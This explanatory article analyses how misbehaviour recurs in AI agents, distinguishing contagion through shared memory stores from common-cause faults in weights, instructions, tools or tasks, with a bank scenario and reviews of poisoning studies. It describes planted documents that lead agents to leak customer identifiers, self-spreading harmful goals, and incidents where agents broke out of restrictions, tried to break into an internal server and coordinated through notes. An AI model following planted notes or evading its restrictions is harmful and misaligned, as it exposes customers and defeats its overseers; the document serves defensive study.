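# Reinfection of AI agents after a misdiagnosed incident: contagion treated as common cause, and the reverse

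## How many copies of one AI agent come to misbehave together

Reinfection occurs when a harmful behaviour returns in repaired or replaced AI agents because they have again read the text that causes it. When many copies of one agent misbehave in the same way at about the same time, the behaviour may have spread from copy to copy through shared notes and files. Alternatively, each copy may have produced it independently because they all run the same model, follow the same instructions or work on the same task. A responder who mistakes one cause for the other repairs the wrong part and leaves the fault in place, which makes reinfection more likely.

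An AI agent is a large language model (a neural network that generates text) together with software that lets the model act, such as by searching files, sending messages or running programs. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model continues from there. An organisation that needs more capacity starts more copies of the agent.

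### The parts of an agent, and how long each lasts

Every copy of the agent uses the same model weights, which are numbers set during training, and ordinary use does not change them. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives in every session. The context is everything the model receives as input when it generates its next piece of text: the system prompt, the user's messages, results from tools, and passages from documents. A file in a database does not affect the model until software copies it into the context.

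Private memory consists of the notes one agent keeps for its own later use, including summaries. Because a context has a limited length, on long jobs the model summarizes the conversation so far and starts a new context from the summary. A shared store is any place that several agents read and write, such as a memory database, a document collection, a message board, a file system or a cache. Tools are the programs the agent can call.

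Shared stores are now a standard product. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes one that a developer attaches to a session, where it appears as a directory of text files. By default, the agent can read and write these files, and whatever one session writes reaches the other sessions that share the store. Several agents can work on the same store at once, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*.

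These parts have very different lifetimes.

| Part | When a new session starts | When the operator changes the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay | Change |
| Standing instructions | Stay | Stay, unless the operator edits them |
| Context | Goes | Goes, unless the software reloads it |
| Private memory | Stays | Stays |
| Shared stores | Stay | Stay |
| Tools | Stay | Stay |

Restarting an agent can bring back its old context, along with anything harmful in it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps a log of everything that happened in a session outside the program that runs the model. If that program crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. Only a new session starts with a fresh context, and even then the agent may open its memory directory and read the same notes as before.

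An agent's memory store can stay in place when its model is replaced. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) point out that a store may build up over months or years while models change much sooner, so a new model often inherits the old store. They had two small open models read each other's memories of 48 invented histories. Facts in a fixed format served either model about equally well, but free-text notes were less portable. With those notes, accuracy changed by about 10 percentage points in one direction of the swap and by about 13 in the other.

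While Goyal and Ray measured forgetfulness, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmful notes survive too, in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*. They put a harmful goal in one agent's instructions and gave that agent a task in which it could not act on the goal. A second agent then received neutral instructions, an unrelated task and the first agent's memory. In 58% of runs across 11 models, the first agent wrote the goal down and the second carried it out. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the goal from the first agent's instructions. Goals could last through 100 sessions of unrelated work, and they passed from weaker models to more capable ones.

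### Fifty agents and an account number

Suppose a bank runs 50 copies of a customer-service agent. Each copy answers customers by chat, looks up accounts with the same tool, and files a short note on every finished case in a shared store. All 50 copies search this store before they answer. One Monday, several copies start giving full account numbers to people who have not verified their identity.

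In one version of the story, the misbehavior spreads through written notes. The bank has used the same model for months. On Sunday, a customer cannot get through the identity check, so agent 17 gives out the account number to move things along, and the customer leaves satisfied. Agent 17 then files a note saying that for locked accounts, agents should give the full number first because it saves time. On Monday, agent 4 meets a locked account, finds the note, follows it and files a similar one. Each new note makes the advice easier to find, and by evening 30 copies of the agent are following it.

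In contagion, harmful behaviour passes from one agent to another through text or files that one writes and another reads. This can happen without an attacker. In experiments in *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user's request to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, once stored in memory, led agents to act on high-stakes tasks without checking. An attacker can also cause contagion deliberately. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) placed documents written like compliance policies in a store that three report-writing agents shared. For 59 of the 65 documents, the agents cited the text as authority for including forbidden customer identifiers in their reports, and then included them.

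Misbehaviour spreads between agents when one agent reads a bad note and then acts on it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) calls these two steps exposure and adoption. To measure adoption, the researchers ran four model set-ups with and without exposure to unsafe work. The agents took prohibited actions in 0 to 5% of cases on normal tasks, and in 40 to 95% of cases when the researchers inserted a half-finished piece of unsafe work and told the agent to continue. An agent that almost never invents a bad shortcut may therefore still follow one readily. The researchers supplied the unsafe work themselves, so they did not measure how often it would arise naturally or how far it would spread.

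Contagion can spread between agents even if nobody has set up a shared store for them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists routes that include messages between agents, shared memory, and data that agents pass to tools or write into common files. Wu and colleagues found that a widely available coding-agent program, in its default configuration, put separate test environments on one network, where one could read a file that another served. When Das and colleagues removed the memory tool, agents wrote their goals into ordinary files in 74% of sessions, and 11% of runs still ended with a later agent carrying the goal out. A bank therefore cannot rule out contagion just because it has no official shared memory.

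In the other version, the notes are harmless and the fault is in the model. On Sunday night the supplier releases an update, and all 50 copies switch to it. The supplier's training rewarded complete answers, and the updated model gives an account number whenever a customer mentions a locked account. Agents 4 and 17 both disclose numbers, and each would do so even without the other.

In a common-cause failure, agents misbehave alike without influencing each other, because they share a model, an instruction, a tool or a task. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, make the same distinction between contagion and common cause. They use "conformity bias" for agents that reinforce each other's errors as they interact, and "monoculture collapse" for agents that fail together because of how someone specified the system. In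 their hypothetical example, five fraud-detection agents derive from one base model. A new fraud exploits a pattern that the base model misreads, so all five agents miss it, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

### Why the first day's logs can look the same

An investigator at the bank opens Monday's log for agent 4. A customer asked about a locked account. The agent searched the store, found agent 17's note, and gave out the number. Either contagion or the faulty update could have left these entries. If the update was the cause, agent 17, which also runs the updated model, disclosed a number on Sunday night because of it and then filed a note. Agent 4 found that note but would have disclosed the number without it. Telling the two causes apart requires knowing what agent 4 would have done without the note, which an ordinary log does not record.

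Timing is limited evidence of whether a fault spread between copies or came from a shared update. A bad update can seem to spread gradually, because suppliers often release updates in stages and a fault appears only when a customer happens to ask a question that triggers it. Contagion can also be fast, since a note that ranks high in every search can reach all 50 copies within the hour. Anthropic had a similar problem in the spring of 2026, when several product changes made its coding assistant worse. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like broad and inconsistent decline. At first the company found it hard to distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback.

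Ahad and colleagues state the problem as a theorem. For any sequence of session logs from an agent whose shared memory contains a poisoned entry, a misaligned agent with a clean memory could have produced an identical sequence. The two explanations need not be equally probable, and an investigator can still delete the entry and run the same case again. The conclusion holds for someone who has only the logs on the first day, but the paper also extends it to inspection of a model's internal activations, which identical logs alone do not justify.

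Agreement among the agents does not show how they came to act alike either. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that correlated failure can be indistinguishable from genuine agreement. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in a real case, in which agents at OpenAI converged on one improvised message board. The agents might have got there through a hidden channel, common task inputs or independent discovery, and their convergence cannot show which.

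### "Fix the model" covers one common cause of several

The fault may lie in the weights. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI traced part of the habit to training for a "Nerdy" personality option, in which it had unknowingly given high rewards to such language. A copy with an empty memory would have the habit too. The right repair for this kind of fault is to retrain the model or return to an earlier version. Switching to another supplier's model may help less than expected. The Gradient Institute cites a study of over 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer roughly 60% of the time.

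Instructions can make copies fail just as uniformly, even when the weights are sound. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that Grok's maker, xAI, blamed an outdated line in the system prompt, not the underlying model. One of Anthropic's changes in April 2026 was also an instruction, which asked for less wordy answers. Anthropic withdrew it four days later. Together with other prompt changes, it had lowered the quality of code from three different models, so switching from one of them to another would not have avoided the problem.

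A third possibility is a flawed tool or grader. The bank's look-up tool might start returning the full account number in a field labelled "reference for customer", and all 50 agents would pass it on. Or an automatic checker might reject every reply that lacks the number and send it back for revision. Graders complicate the diagnosis because a grader that scores replies during training leaves its mistake in the model's weights, as in the goblin case. If the supplier retrains the model against the same grader, the fault may return.

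Finally, the task itself may be impossible. OpenAI's technical report on a 2026 security incident describes a training task in May that required documents from Google Drive, although the agent had no internet access. The company had not meant to set such a task. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to break into an internal server that supplied software packages. The bank could create similar pressure by telling its agents to resolve every case in a single chat while the identity-check service was down. A better model might report that it was stuck, so the weights matter here too, but every copy will face the same pressure until the bank changes the task.

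### Two causes against two remedies

Responders tend to use one of two remedies. A model-side remedy retrains, replaces or rolls back the model. A store-side remedy deletes, restores or isolates memories, documents and channels. In the bank's case, with the common cause in the weights, these remedies give four outcomes.

| Actual cause | Model-side remedy | Store-side remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Contagion through the shared store | **Mismatch.** The note is still in the store, and the repaired agents read it. | Match. The agents no longer find the note. |
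| Common cause in the weights | Match. The model no longer produces the disclosure. | **Mismatch.** The store is clean, but the model still discloses numbers and files new notes about it. |

The bold cells are the misdiagnosed incidents. In both, the behaviour can come back after the bank has closed the case, from the store in the upper cell and from the model in the lower one. If the cause is an instruction, a tool or a task, neither column's fix removes it, and the bank has to correct the cause directly.

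Both rows can be true of the same incident, as in the one OpenAI's report describes. On 12 May 2026, an agent whose task depended on an inaccessible protein database file left a note on the package server, asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. From the next day, other agents found such notes and began to write their own. The blocked tasks gave separate agents the same reason to look for a way round their restrictions, and the notes let them share what they found. Deleting the notes without fixing the tasks would have left agents with the same reason to write new ones, and the existing notes would have stayed on the server if only the tasks had been fixed.

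## What counts as reinfection, relapse and re-emergence

A recurrence is any return of the harmful behaviour after responders thought a remedy had worked. Suppose the bank applies a remedy on Tuesday and sees no disclosures on Wednesday. On Thursday, agent 4 again gives an account number to someone who has not verified their identity. To classify this recurrence, the bank has to find out where the harmful content was on Wednesday.

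Reinfection occurs when a repaired or clean agent takes in contaminated content from a shared store. On Tuesday, a bank rolled back its agents' model but left the notes in their shared store, which may have been contaminated. On Thursday, agent 4 searched the store, found agent 17's note and followed it. Cleaning or isolating the store would have prevented this.

A relapse comes from contamination left in the agent's private memory, or in summaries derived from it. In this version, the bank deleted every bad note from the shared store, but agent 4 had already copied the advice into a file that no other agent reads. The bank also needed to clear agent 4's private memory, so searching the shared store more thoroughly would not have helped.

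In re-emergence, the model itself produces the behaviour again, with no contaminated text present. The bank wiped the shared store and all 50 private memories on Tuesday, but the updated model still gives out the number whenever a customer mentions a locked account. No customer mentioned one on Wednesday. The bank needed to repair the model or, if the fault lay in an instruction, a tool or the task, correct that instead. A faulty standing instruction is also text, but it counts as a common cause rather than contaminated memory because it comes from the operator.

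| Kind of recurrence | Where the harmful content was between remedy and return | What would have prevented the return |
|---|---|---|
| Reinfection | In a shared store | Cleaning or isolating that store |
| Relapse | In the agent's private memory or a summary of it | Clearing that memory and its summaries |
| Re-emergence | In no stored text | Repairing the model, or the faulty instruction, tool or task |

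A bad note in the store makes a return a reinfection only if the agent read the note and it made a difference. *MemSecBench* (2026), a set of tests for poisoned agent memory, found that agents stored and later recalled the harmful content in 76.1% of cases, but it shaped their decisions in only 53.7%. If agent 4 would have disclosed the number anyway, the return is a re-emergence, even if the note appears in the log. If the note and the model's fault would each have been enough to cause the return, it is mixed, and fixing only one of them would not have stopped it.

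Whether a memory is private depends on who can write to it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) showed that ordinary documents can act as a shared store. Its simulated assistants had private memories and could not message each other, but their users exchanged reports and other files. The researchers planted an attack in one file that told the assistants to remember a harmful goal and add it to future files. The assistants also sent their files through the attacker's web service, which restored the full text of the attack. In one run with 30 assistants, a single file written at step 5 directly infected 14 of them over the next 41 steps.

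Wiping one assistant's memory during such an outbreak would leave it open to reinfection from the next file. Withdrawing the files but keeping the memories would leave it open to relapse, because infected assistants retained the goal and the instruction almost intact for as long as the researchers tracked them, up to 15 steps. The researchers did not test either remedy.

*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a study of hostile language in simulated online discussions, uses these words differently. It defines "relapse under re-exposure" as a return of hostility when hostile text from earlier agents gets back into the conversation or its summaries. Under the definitions here, that is reinfection if the text comes from a transcript that several agents share. The paper also uses "self-reinfection" for cases where an agent's own hostile output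 becomes context for later replies. This is a form of write-back, which means saving an agent's outputs to a store that later sessions read. A problem that returns this way is a relapse if the store is private and a reinfection if it is shared.

### What malaria and tuberculosis add

Doctors distinguish kinds of recurrence because each needs a different response. *Plasmodium vivax*, a parasite that causes malaria, can lie dormant in the liver after drugs have cleared it from the blood. A patient who falls ill again may have a relapse from these dormant parasites or a reinfection from a new mosquito bite (Taylor, Watson and colleagues, 2019, *Resolving the cause of recurrent Plasmodium vivax malaria probabilistically*). The treatment may also have failed to clear the blood, which doctors call recrudescence. For an agent, the current context corresponds roughly to the blood, private memory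 to the liver and the shared store to the mosquitoes.

Standard malaria drugs act only on parasites in the blood, while primaquine also kills those in the liver. Taylor and colleagues analysed 1,441 recurrences among patients on the Thailand–Myanmar border and estimated, from the time between episodes, that relapses made up about 95% of recurrences in patients who had not received high-dose primaquine. Among those who had, about 12% were relapses and nearly all the rest were reinfections.

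Confusing reinfection with relapse can make an effective remedy look ineffective. In one of the two trials, the estimated failure rate of high-dose primaquine was 12% before the researchers adjusted for reinfections and 3% afterwards. A bank could likewise abandon a sound model repair because its agents kept picking up the behaviour from the store.

In tuberculosis, researchers can often tell relapse from reinfection by comparing the bacteria's genomes before and after treatment. Bryant, Harris and colleagues (2013) did this for 47 patients in *Whole-genome sequencing to establish relapse or re-infection with Mycobacterium tuberculosis*. In 33 patients, the two samples differed at no more than six positions, which the researchers took as relapse. In three others, the samples differed at more than 1,300 positions, so these patients had caught a new strain. Six more had mixed infections, and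 the other five had a single positive test without signs of illness.

Re-emergence has no counterpart in malaria or tuberculosis. Neither disease can start in a patient who carries no parasite or bacterium, but a model can produce the harmful behaviour without picking it up from another agent. For example, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the evaluation group METR found that at OpenAI, an agent that judged its task unsolvable by legitimate means started a new message board and posted the first message on 8 July 2026.

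The other difference is that text can be copied exactly. Agent 4's private file may be identical to agent 17's shared note, so the wording cannot show which one agent 4 followed on Thursday. Tuberculosis researchers face a milder form of this problem. Hatherell, Colijn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Interpreting whole genome sequencing for investigating tuberculosis transmission* that a patient can catch a genetically identical strain a second time. Telling relapse from reinfection may be impossible where local strains vary little.

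### Code Red and the limits of a restart

Reinfection also has a precedent in ordinary software. In July 2001 the Code Red worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spread among web servers running Microsoft's Internet Information Server and infected more than 250,000 systems in nine hours, according to an advisory from CERT/CC (2001), a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The worm existed only in a server's working memory, so a restart removed it. But the server still had the flaw that had let the worm in, and other infected machines were still attacking, so the worm could return from them. An earlier advisory from CERT/CC (2001) therefore warned that reinfection was very likely without the vendor's patch, which closed the flaw.

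Restarting an agent may achieve less than restarting a server did in 2001. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested an attack that writes itself into the agent's own instruction file. Once written, the harmful text was still there after five restarts in every trial. An agent that follows the text again without new contact with other agents has relapsed.

Code Red's patch also gave stronger protection than agents can expect from current defences against bad notes. The patch removed one flaw, so a patched server was safe from the worm even while infected machines kept attacking it. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for a risky tool in agents' memories, then tried to counter it by storing system rules separately from user preferences and telling the agents that the rules always took priority. The agents still chose the risky tool in 3% to 100% of trials, depending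 on the model and the agent software.

### Hard cases

#### A new model reads notes left by an old one

Suppose the bank switches to another supplier's model, and the new model reads the old notes. If the notes are in the shared store, the return is a reinfection, because a clean model took in contaminated content from outside. If they are in agent 4's private memory, which the bank gave to the new model, it is a relapse. The weights have changed, but the agent keeps its role and its files, which already contained the harmful advice.

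Switching to another supplier's model offers little protection in either case. In Xu and colleagues' tests without the added defence, a stored preference led agents to choose the risky tool in at least 97% of trials with each of three suppliers' models, even after the researchers had cleared the conversation. Agents with clean or harmless memories never chose it.

#### A summary keeps the harmful rule after the original is gone

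Agent 4 may have summarized a week of notes in one line, "locked accounts: number first", before the bank deleted the notes. The summary counts as a copy here, and the problem can return from it even though the original notes are gone. That return is a relapse if only agent 4 reads the summary, and a reinfection if all the agents read it.

Summarizing removes some harmful rules. When Xu and colleagues had agents summarize each conversation before saving it, the planted preference reached memory in 61% to 64% of trials, down from nearly all. Whenever it reached memory, the agent chose the risky tool. *Zombie Agents* (2026) likewise found that shortening, summarizing and ranking memories do not reliably remove malicious instructions. Wang and colleagues found that a summary can also pass an automatic check for hostile language and still make later replies more hostile.

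#### The supplier retrains the model on logs of the incident

Monday's logs contain many conversations in which an agent gave out the number and the customer left satisfied. Suppose the supplier trains the next version on these conversations as examples of good service. The new version then discloses numbers even though the bank has emptied every store.

This is re-emergence. The behaviour may once have spread through notes, but it returns without any contaminated text in the model's context, so emptying the stores again would not stop it. The supplier has to go back to an earlier version of the model or retrain it without those examples. If the bank also keeps the logs in a document collection that the agents search, the logs can cause reinfection as well.

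Incident records can also help repair a model. Wang and colleagues ran the same discussions with a hostile participant and with a neutral one. They then trained a small open model to prefer the replies from the neutral version even when the conversation was hostile. The average toxicity that the hostile participant added to other agents' replies fell from 0.130 to 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect of training on an incident therefore depends on which replies the training rewards.

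#### The behaviour returns in different words

On Thursday, agent 4 files a note recommending that agents "read back the complete reference to speed up locked cases". None of the deleted notes used this phrase, but this is still a recurrence because the agent is again giving account numbers to unverified people. The bank should define the behaviour by the prohibited action, not the wording.

New wording does not settle which kind of recurrence has occurred, because agents often paraphrase what they have read. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, infected assistants passed on the attack's instruction in 68% of the files they wrote, but word for word in only 55%. Vivax malaria poses a similar problem. Between half and two thirds of relapses involve parasites of a different genetic type from those in the first illness, according to *Determinants of relapse periodicity in Plasmodium vivax malaria*. One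 explanation is that a new infection activates parasites that an older one left dormant in the liver.

Tracing copied text can help the bank find a source, but the lack of a match does not prove re-emergence. The bank cannot classify the incident until it knows whether agent 4 still discloses numbers when it has received none of the old text, reworded or not.

#### The first remedy never worked

If the disclosures continued all through Wednesday, the remedy failed, and calling Thursday's case a recurrence would wrongly suggest that the behaviour had stopped. Doctors make the same distinction. Guidelines from the medical charity MSF class a returning tuberculosis patient as a relapse or recurrence only if the last treatment ended in "cured" or "treatment completed", and they put treatment failure in a separate category.

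A Wednesday with no incidents makes the case harder to classify, because the bank may have had no customers with locked accounts that day. The bank can provisionally record a recurrence and then check whether the remedy removed what it was meant to remove. If Tuesday's remedy was to delete agent 17's note and a second copy is still in the same store, the remedy failed. If the note is gone and agent 4 was following its own private file, the return is a relapse.

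Such a check can change the diagnosis. *Whole-genome sequencing differentiates relapse from re-infection in TB* re-examined 11 cases that doctors had reported as relapses. Four were true relapses, three were reinfections and three were both. In the remaining case, the original treatment had failed.

Repairs to agent memory need checking as well. In *MemSecBench*, which covered 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and model, repairs removed the harmful memory and kept the harmless ones in 56.1% of cases. The other repairs failed more often because they damaged harmless memories than because they left harmful ones behind.

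Xu and colleagues also tested correcting an agent in the conversation after it had used the risky tool, without deleting the preference for that tool from its memory. In every trial, the agent went back to the risky tool when it retrieved the preference during a later task. They call this relapse, but the term fits only if the agent followed the correction for a while, because otherwise the correction had failed from the start.

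## When the model is repaired but the contaminated memory stays

Suppose the bank decides on Tuesday that Sunday's update caused the disclosures, and it goes back to the previous model. In fact the cause was agent 17's note. The disclosures can resume in the next session, because changing the model affects only one of the five steps that led to them:

1. An agent, a user or an outsider writes text to the shared store. Agent 17's note described a shortcut from a single case.
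2. The store keeps the words without a record of their origin. Nothing marks the note as one agent's improvisation.
3. Another agent meets a similar case and searches the store, which returns the note alongside the bank's real policies.
4. The agent takes the note for guidance and follows it.
5. The agent files a note on its own case, so the store now holds two documents with the same advice.

At step 4, the restored model reads the same notes as the updated one. If it follows written guidance just as readily, it gives out the number. The bank can't solve this by choosing a model that ignores the store, because the agents need the store to apply real policies.

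Step 2 makes the error easy to miss. According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), an agent can still read a claim that has lost its source, but it cannot tell whether the claim came from a web page, a user's preference, a model's guess or an authorised policy. Checking the wording later does not recover this information. Ahad and colleagues point out that three widely used agent frameworks, LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, do not label stored documents with their origin by default.

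### An experiment with planted compliance documents

Ahad and colleagues call it the "Misattribution Gap" when responders see misbehaviour, blame the model, retrain it and leave the contaminated text in memory. To study this error, they built a pipeline in which one agent looked up policies, a second summarized the obligations in them, and a third wrote a report for executives. All three agents searched a shared store of 90 ordinary documents, and each search returned the three closest matches. After each session, the system saved the agents' outputs to the same store.

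The researchers prepared 70 false compliance documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records. Each was meant to get a forbidden identifier, such as a customer or patient number, into the reports. The researchers ran the pipeline with and without each document, using five open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters.

Of the 70 documents, 65 raised the share of agent outputs containing a forbidden identifier on every model, by an average of 51 percentage points on Mistral-7B and 69 on gpt-oss-20b, the main model. The other five made no difference to gpt-oss-20b because it included the identifier anyway. A literal text search found the identifier in 19.5% of outputs, but the figure was 87.7% when another model judged whether an output contained it in substance.

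Safety filters gave little warning. Two of the four that the researchers tried, including one trained to catch poisoned memory, passed all 70 documents. The researchers attribute this to the documents' official tone, which they tested by reducing five documents to bare orders. A general-purpose filter then blocked four of the five, so official wording may help a document through, but the two filters that had passed everything still blocked only one each.

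It is less clear whether people would have noticed. Three annotators who did not know the study's purpose rated most of the candidate documents for plausibility and for how worrying they were. The published worry scale runs from 1 (highly concerning) to 5 (no concern at all), but the researchers kept documents that scored 2.5 or lower, so either they printed the scale backwards or they kept the documents that worried the annotators most.

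To see how the effect developed, the team followed 14 of the stronger documents on four of the models over 20 sessions. They defined safety as the share of outputs without the identifier, relative to that share at the start of the same poisoned run. Safety fell to 19.3% of its starting value by session 5 and was still 19.3% at session 20. For example, if 40% of outputs had been clean at the start, about 8% would have been clean by session 5. In matching runs without a planted document, safety rose by about 14%. The researchers had picked these 14 documents for their strength, so the full set of 70 would probably have done less damage.

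Saving the agents' own reports back to memory added little, because in 57% of these runs the agents adopted the planted rule immediately. For a bank that has just replaced its model, the trouble can therefore start again the first time a search finds the note.

### Three methods of attribution disagreed

Ahad and colleagues then tested whether automatic tools would trace the harm to the memory. On 64 cases in which a planted document had caused harm, they tried three methods from Who&When, a study of how to find the source of failures in groups of agents.

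| How the method reads the log | Verdict on the 64 cases |
|---|---|
| All at once | Memory in 32, model in 32 |
| By repeatedly halving it to locate the failure | Model in all 64 |
| Step by step | "Memory ambiguous" in all 64 |

The researchers report in their abstract that the attribution system identified the model as the cause in all 64 cases, and in their conclusion they extend this to every attribution tool. But only the second method identified the model every time. The first did no better than chance, and the third was inconclusive. The researchers argue that a company with an ambiguous result would retrain its model by default, but they did not test how companies respond.

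The design also makes the second result hard to interpret. Memory was the true cause in every case, so a method that blamed the model for every failure would have produced the same 64 wrong answers. Cases where the model was really at fault would have exposed such a method. The researchers left out five such cases, in which gpt-oss-20b included the identifier without any planted document.

They also report a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻²², the probability that a method with 53.5% accuracy would be wrong 64 times in a row (0.465⁶⁴). The 53.5% comes from a different task, naming the agent responsible for an ordinary failure. The p-value therefore shows that the second method did badly here, which is already clear from the 64 errors. Investigators have good reason to distrust automatic readings of a log, but these results do not establish that such tools always identify the model as the cause.

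### What the indistinguishability theorem rules out

Ahad and colleagues support their case with their theorem about identical logs. The proof starts from the logs of a poisoned pipeline, then replaces the planted document with harmless filler and the healthy model with one trained to include the identifier equally often. The two pipelines' outputs match and the safety filters pass both documents, so the researchers conclude that nobody auditing the model can tell the pipelines apart.

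However, their own definition of a session log includes the text each agent retrieved. Anyone who read that text would see that one log contained a document calling for customer numbers and the other contained filler. The agents' written reasoning would also help, if the operator kept it, because it usually cited the planted document as the authority. Finding the document in the log would still not prove that it caused the disclosure, which is the difficulty the bank has with agent 17's note.

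The proof also has a technical gap. The store ranks documents by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The researchers give the filler an embedding with the same geometric length as the planted document's and infer that the two would rank equally in every search. But embeddings of equal length can point in different directions, and direction affects the ranking.

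The researchers list red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke a model to find its faults, among the methods that cannot separate the two causes. That is true only if the testers leave the poisoned store connected. With an empty store, a model with the fault in its weights would still disclose identifiers, while a healthy model would stop. The researchers' own runs without the planted document are a test of this kind. The theorem does not apply to such experiments or to the removal test they propose.

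### Has anyone seen retraining fail?

Ahad and colleagues open with a hypothetical company that retrains its model after a violation. The violation stops, returns one reporting cycle later, and keeps returning after each new round of training. The researchers did not retrain any model or replace the model in a pipeline that had already gone wrong. Their mechanism also does not obviously explain why the violation stops for a cycle. If the document is still in the store, a retrained model that is as compliant as before should break the rule as soon as it retrieves the document.

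The researchers write in their discussion that field data document 31 organisations "in this loop". But their related-work section describes the same 31 as companies that Microsoft's security team had found planting text in the memories of AI assistants, so these companies were doing the poisoning. The paper gives no example of a victim that retrained its model in vain.

The comparison of five models is closer to a real test because replacing the model is one of the model-side remedies. All five followed the planted documents. Switching from gpt-oss-20b, the most affected model, to Mistral-7B, the least affected, would have reduced the average effect by about a quarter.

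Wang and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B and then exposed it to contaminated context in their simulated discussions. This is about as favourable a test as a model-side remedy could get, because the training targeted the situation the model would face.

Retraining roughly halved the average added toxicity but reduced the toxicity of the worst replies much less. The most toxic 5% of replies scored at least 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 before retraining and at least 0.78 afterwards. The researchers got far better results against contaminated text by keeping the original model and rewriting hostile messages and summaries before other agents could read them. This lowered the threshold for the most toxic 5% to 0.14 and the average added toxicity to 0.011, compared with 0.061 after retraining alone. Each discussion was only a few messages long, so the experiment does not show how a retrained model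 would fare over weeks with a contaminated store.

### Corrections and restarts

Some responders leave the weights alone and tell the agent to stop. This correction failed in every trial by Xu and colleagues. In their published example, an agent drafts an email with a risky tool, and the user asks it to use safe tools. Later in the same session, with the correction still in its context, the agent retrieves the stored preference and uses the risky tool again.

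The test somewhat favored this result, because the agents had standing instructions to follow the user's stored preference. Many real assistants have similar instructions, however, since this kind of memory is meant for remembering preferences. At the bank, if a supervisor corrected agent 4 in one chat, the correction would apply only to that chat, and all 50 agents could still find the note.

Conventional security repairs can fail for the same reason. Singh and Singhal (2026) planted malicious content in agents' persistent memory, then patched the vulnerable component, changed the credentials and restarted the agent, as is usual after a break-in. The unauthorised behaviour continued until they purged the memory. They call the problem provenance laundering, in which outside content later carries authority it should not have. None of the repairs changed the model, so the study does not measure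 the effect of retraining.

### Grok 4 searches for its own surname

In July 2025, a newly released model picked up text left over from an earlier failure. Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" during its antisemitic posts, and xAI released Grok 4 the same week. Some users then asked Grok 4 for its surname. xAI explained in a post on X on 15 July that the model had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about the "MechaHitler" remark.

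The shared store in this case was the web. People had posted about the first failure, and the new model found their posts in search results and read them as information about itself. xAI could not delete the meme from the internet, so it changed Grok's instructions to alter what the model did with such a search.

The Grok 4 case is a limited example of reinfection because the model repeated only an association with the earlier episode, not the whole run of antisemitic posts, and because the explanation comes from the company itself. But the case shows that a contaminated store can be outside the responder's control, and that public discussion of an incident can become part of the contamination.

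### Summaries hide the source

A bank that suspects its memory store may search it for anything that looks harmful, but summaries make such a search unreliable. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini keep a running summary of each discussion, every summary passed the toxicity filter. Yet the replies of agents that saw only the summary were still, on average, 0.097 more toxic after a hostile discussion than after a neutral one.

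Clean-up worked much better before the model summarized the messages than after. In a version where agents also saw the message they were answering, the gap was 0.140. Rewriting the summaries that the filter flagged reduced it only to 0.086, because the filter missed most of the content responsible for the gap. When the researchers instead removed hostile messages before the model summarized them, the gap fell to 0.0004. Cleaning the memory store after the summaries are written may therefore be too late, unless the responder also deletes the summaries.

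A summary may keep an instruction but lose its source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) examined consolidation, in which an agent merges its raw records into shorter memories. In one test with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, the laundering rate was 99%, meaning that nearly all the contaminated memories had acquired false authority. The attack succeeded only 8% of the time, so few of these memories had led to harm so far.

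This matters to anyone about to change models. A memory store can look harmless because the current model rarely acts on what it contains, and a more capable or more obedient replacement might act on it more often. The researchers did not test such a swap. But Das and colleagues found that harmful goals could pass through memory from weaker models to more capable ones, so the risk is worth considering before an upgrade as well as after an incident.

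Agents without a memory feature have a similar problem with compaction, the summarizing that lets them continue once their context is full. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) traced instructions from untrusted content through this step until released coding agents carried them out. A memory manager chooses what to save, so the operator can add a check there. But compaction has to process everything in the context, and it merges trusted and untrusted text into one summary.

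Ahad and colleagues propose labelling outside documents as they enter the store, but they acknowledge that an agent can summarise a labelled document and the system can then treat the summary as internal. For this defence to work, the label would have to stay with the content each time it is rewritten.

### Contamination that does not expire

The bank can't count on old notes dropping out of use while the restored model works, although ordinary planted text sometimes does disappear this way. *Zombie Agents* tested agents that kept only their most recent history, and standard attacks faded once newer material pushed them out. The paper also tested text that told the agent to revisit its source before each action. Each visit put a fresh copy into the history, and the text was still there in every round of a test that lasted more than 20 rounds.

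They also tested agents that search a large memory for relevant entries. The planted text accumulated about two and a half times as many copies in that memory as ordinary attacks did, and the agents retrieved it even during unrelated tasks. Neither kind of memory would have dropped the text because of its age alone.

The way an agent stored its experience made more difference. Agents that kept verbatim histories carried out the planted command in about 77% of later rounds. The rate was about 12% for agents that stored written reflections on their sessions, and between 3% and 15% for those that distilled their experience into general lessons. However, the researchers warn that a command that survives the process can become a permanent rule. The experiments kept the models' weights fixed, so they show how long contamination can last in memory but not how a new model would respond to it.

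### A model that resists bad notes

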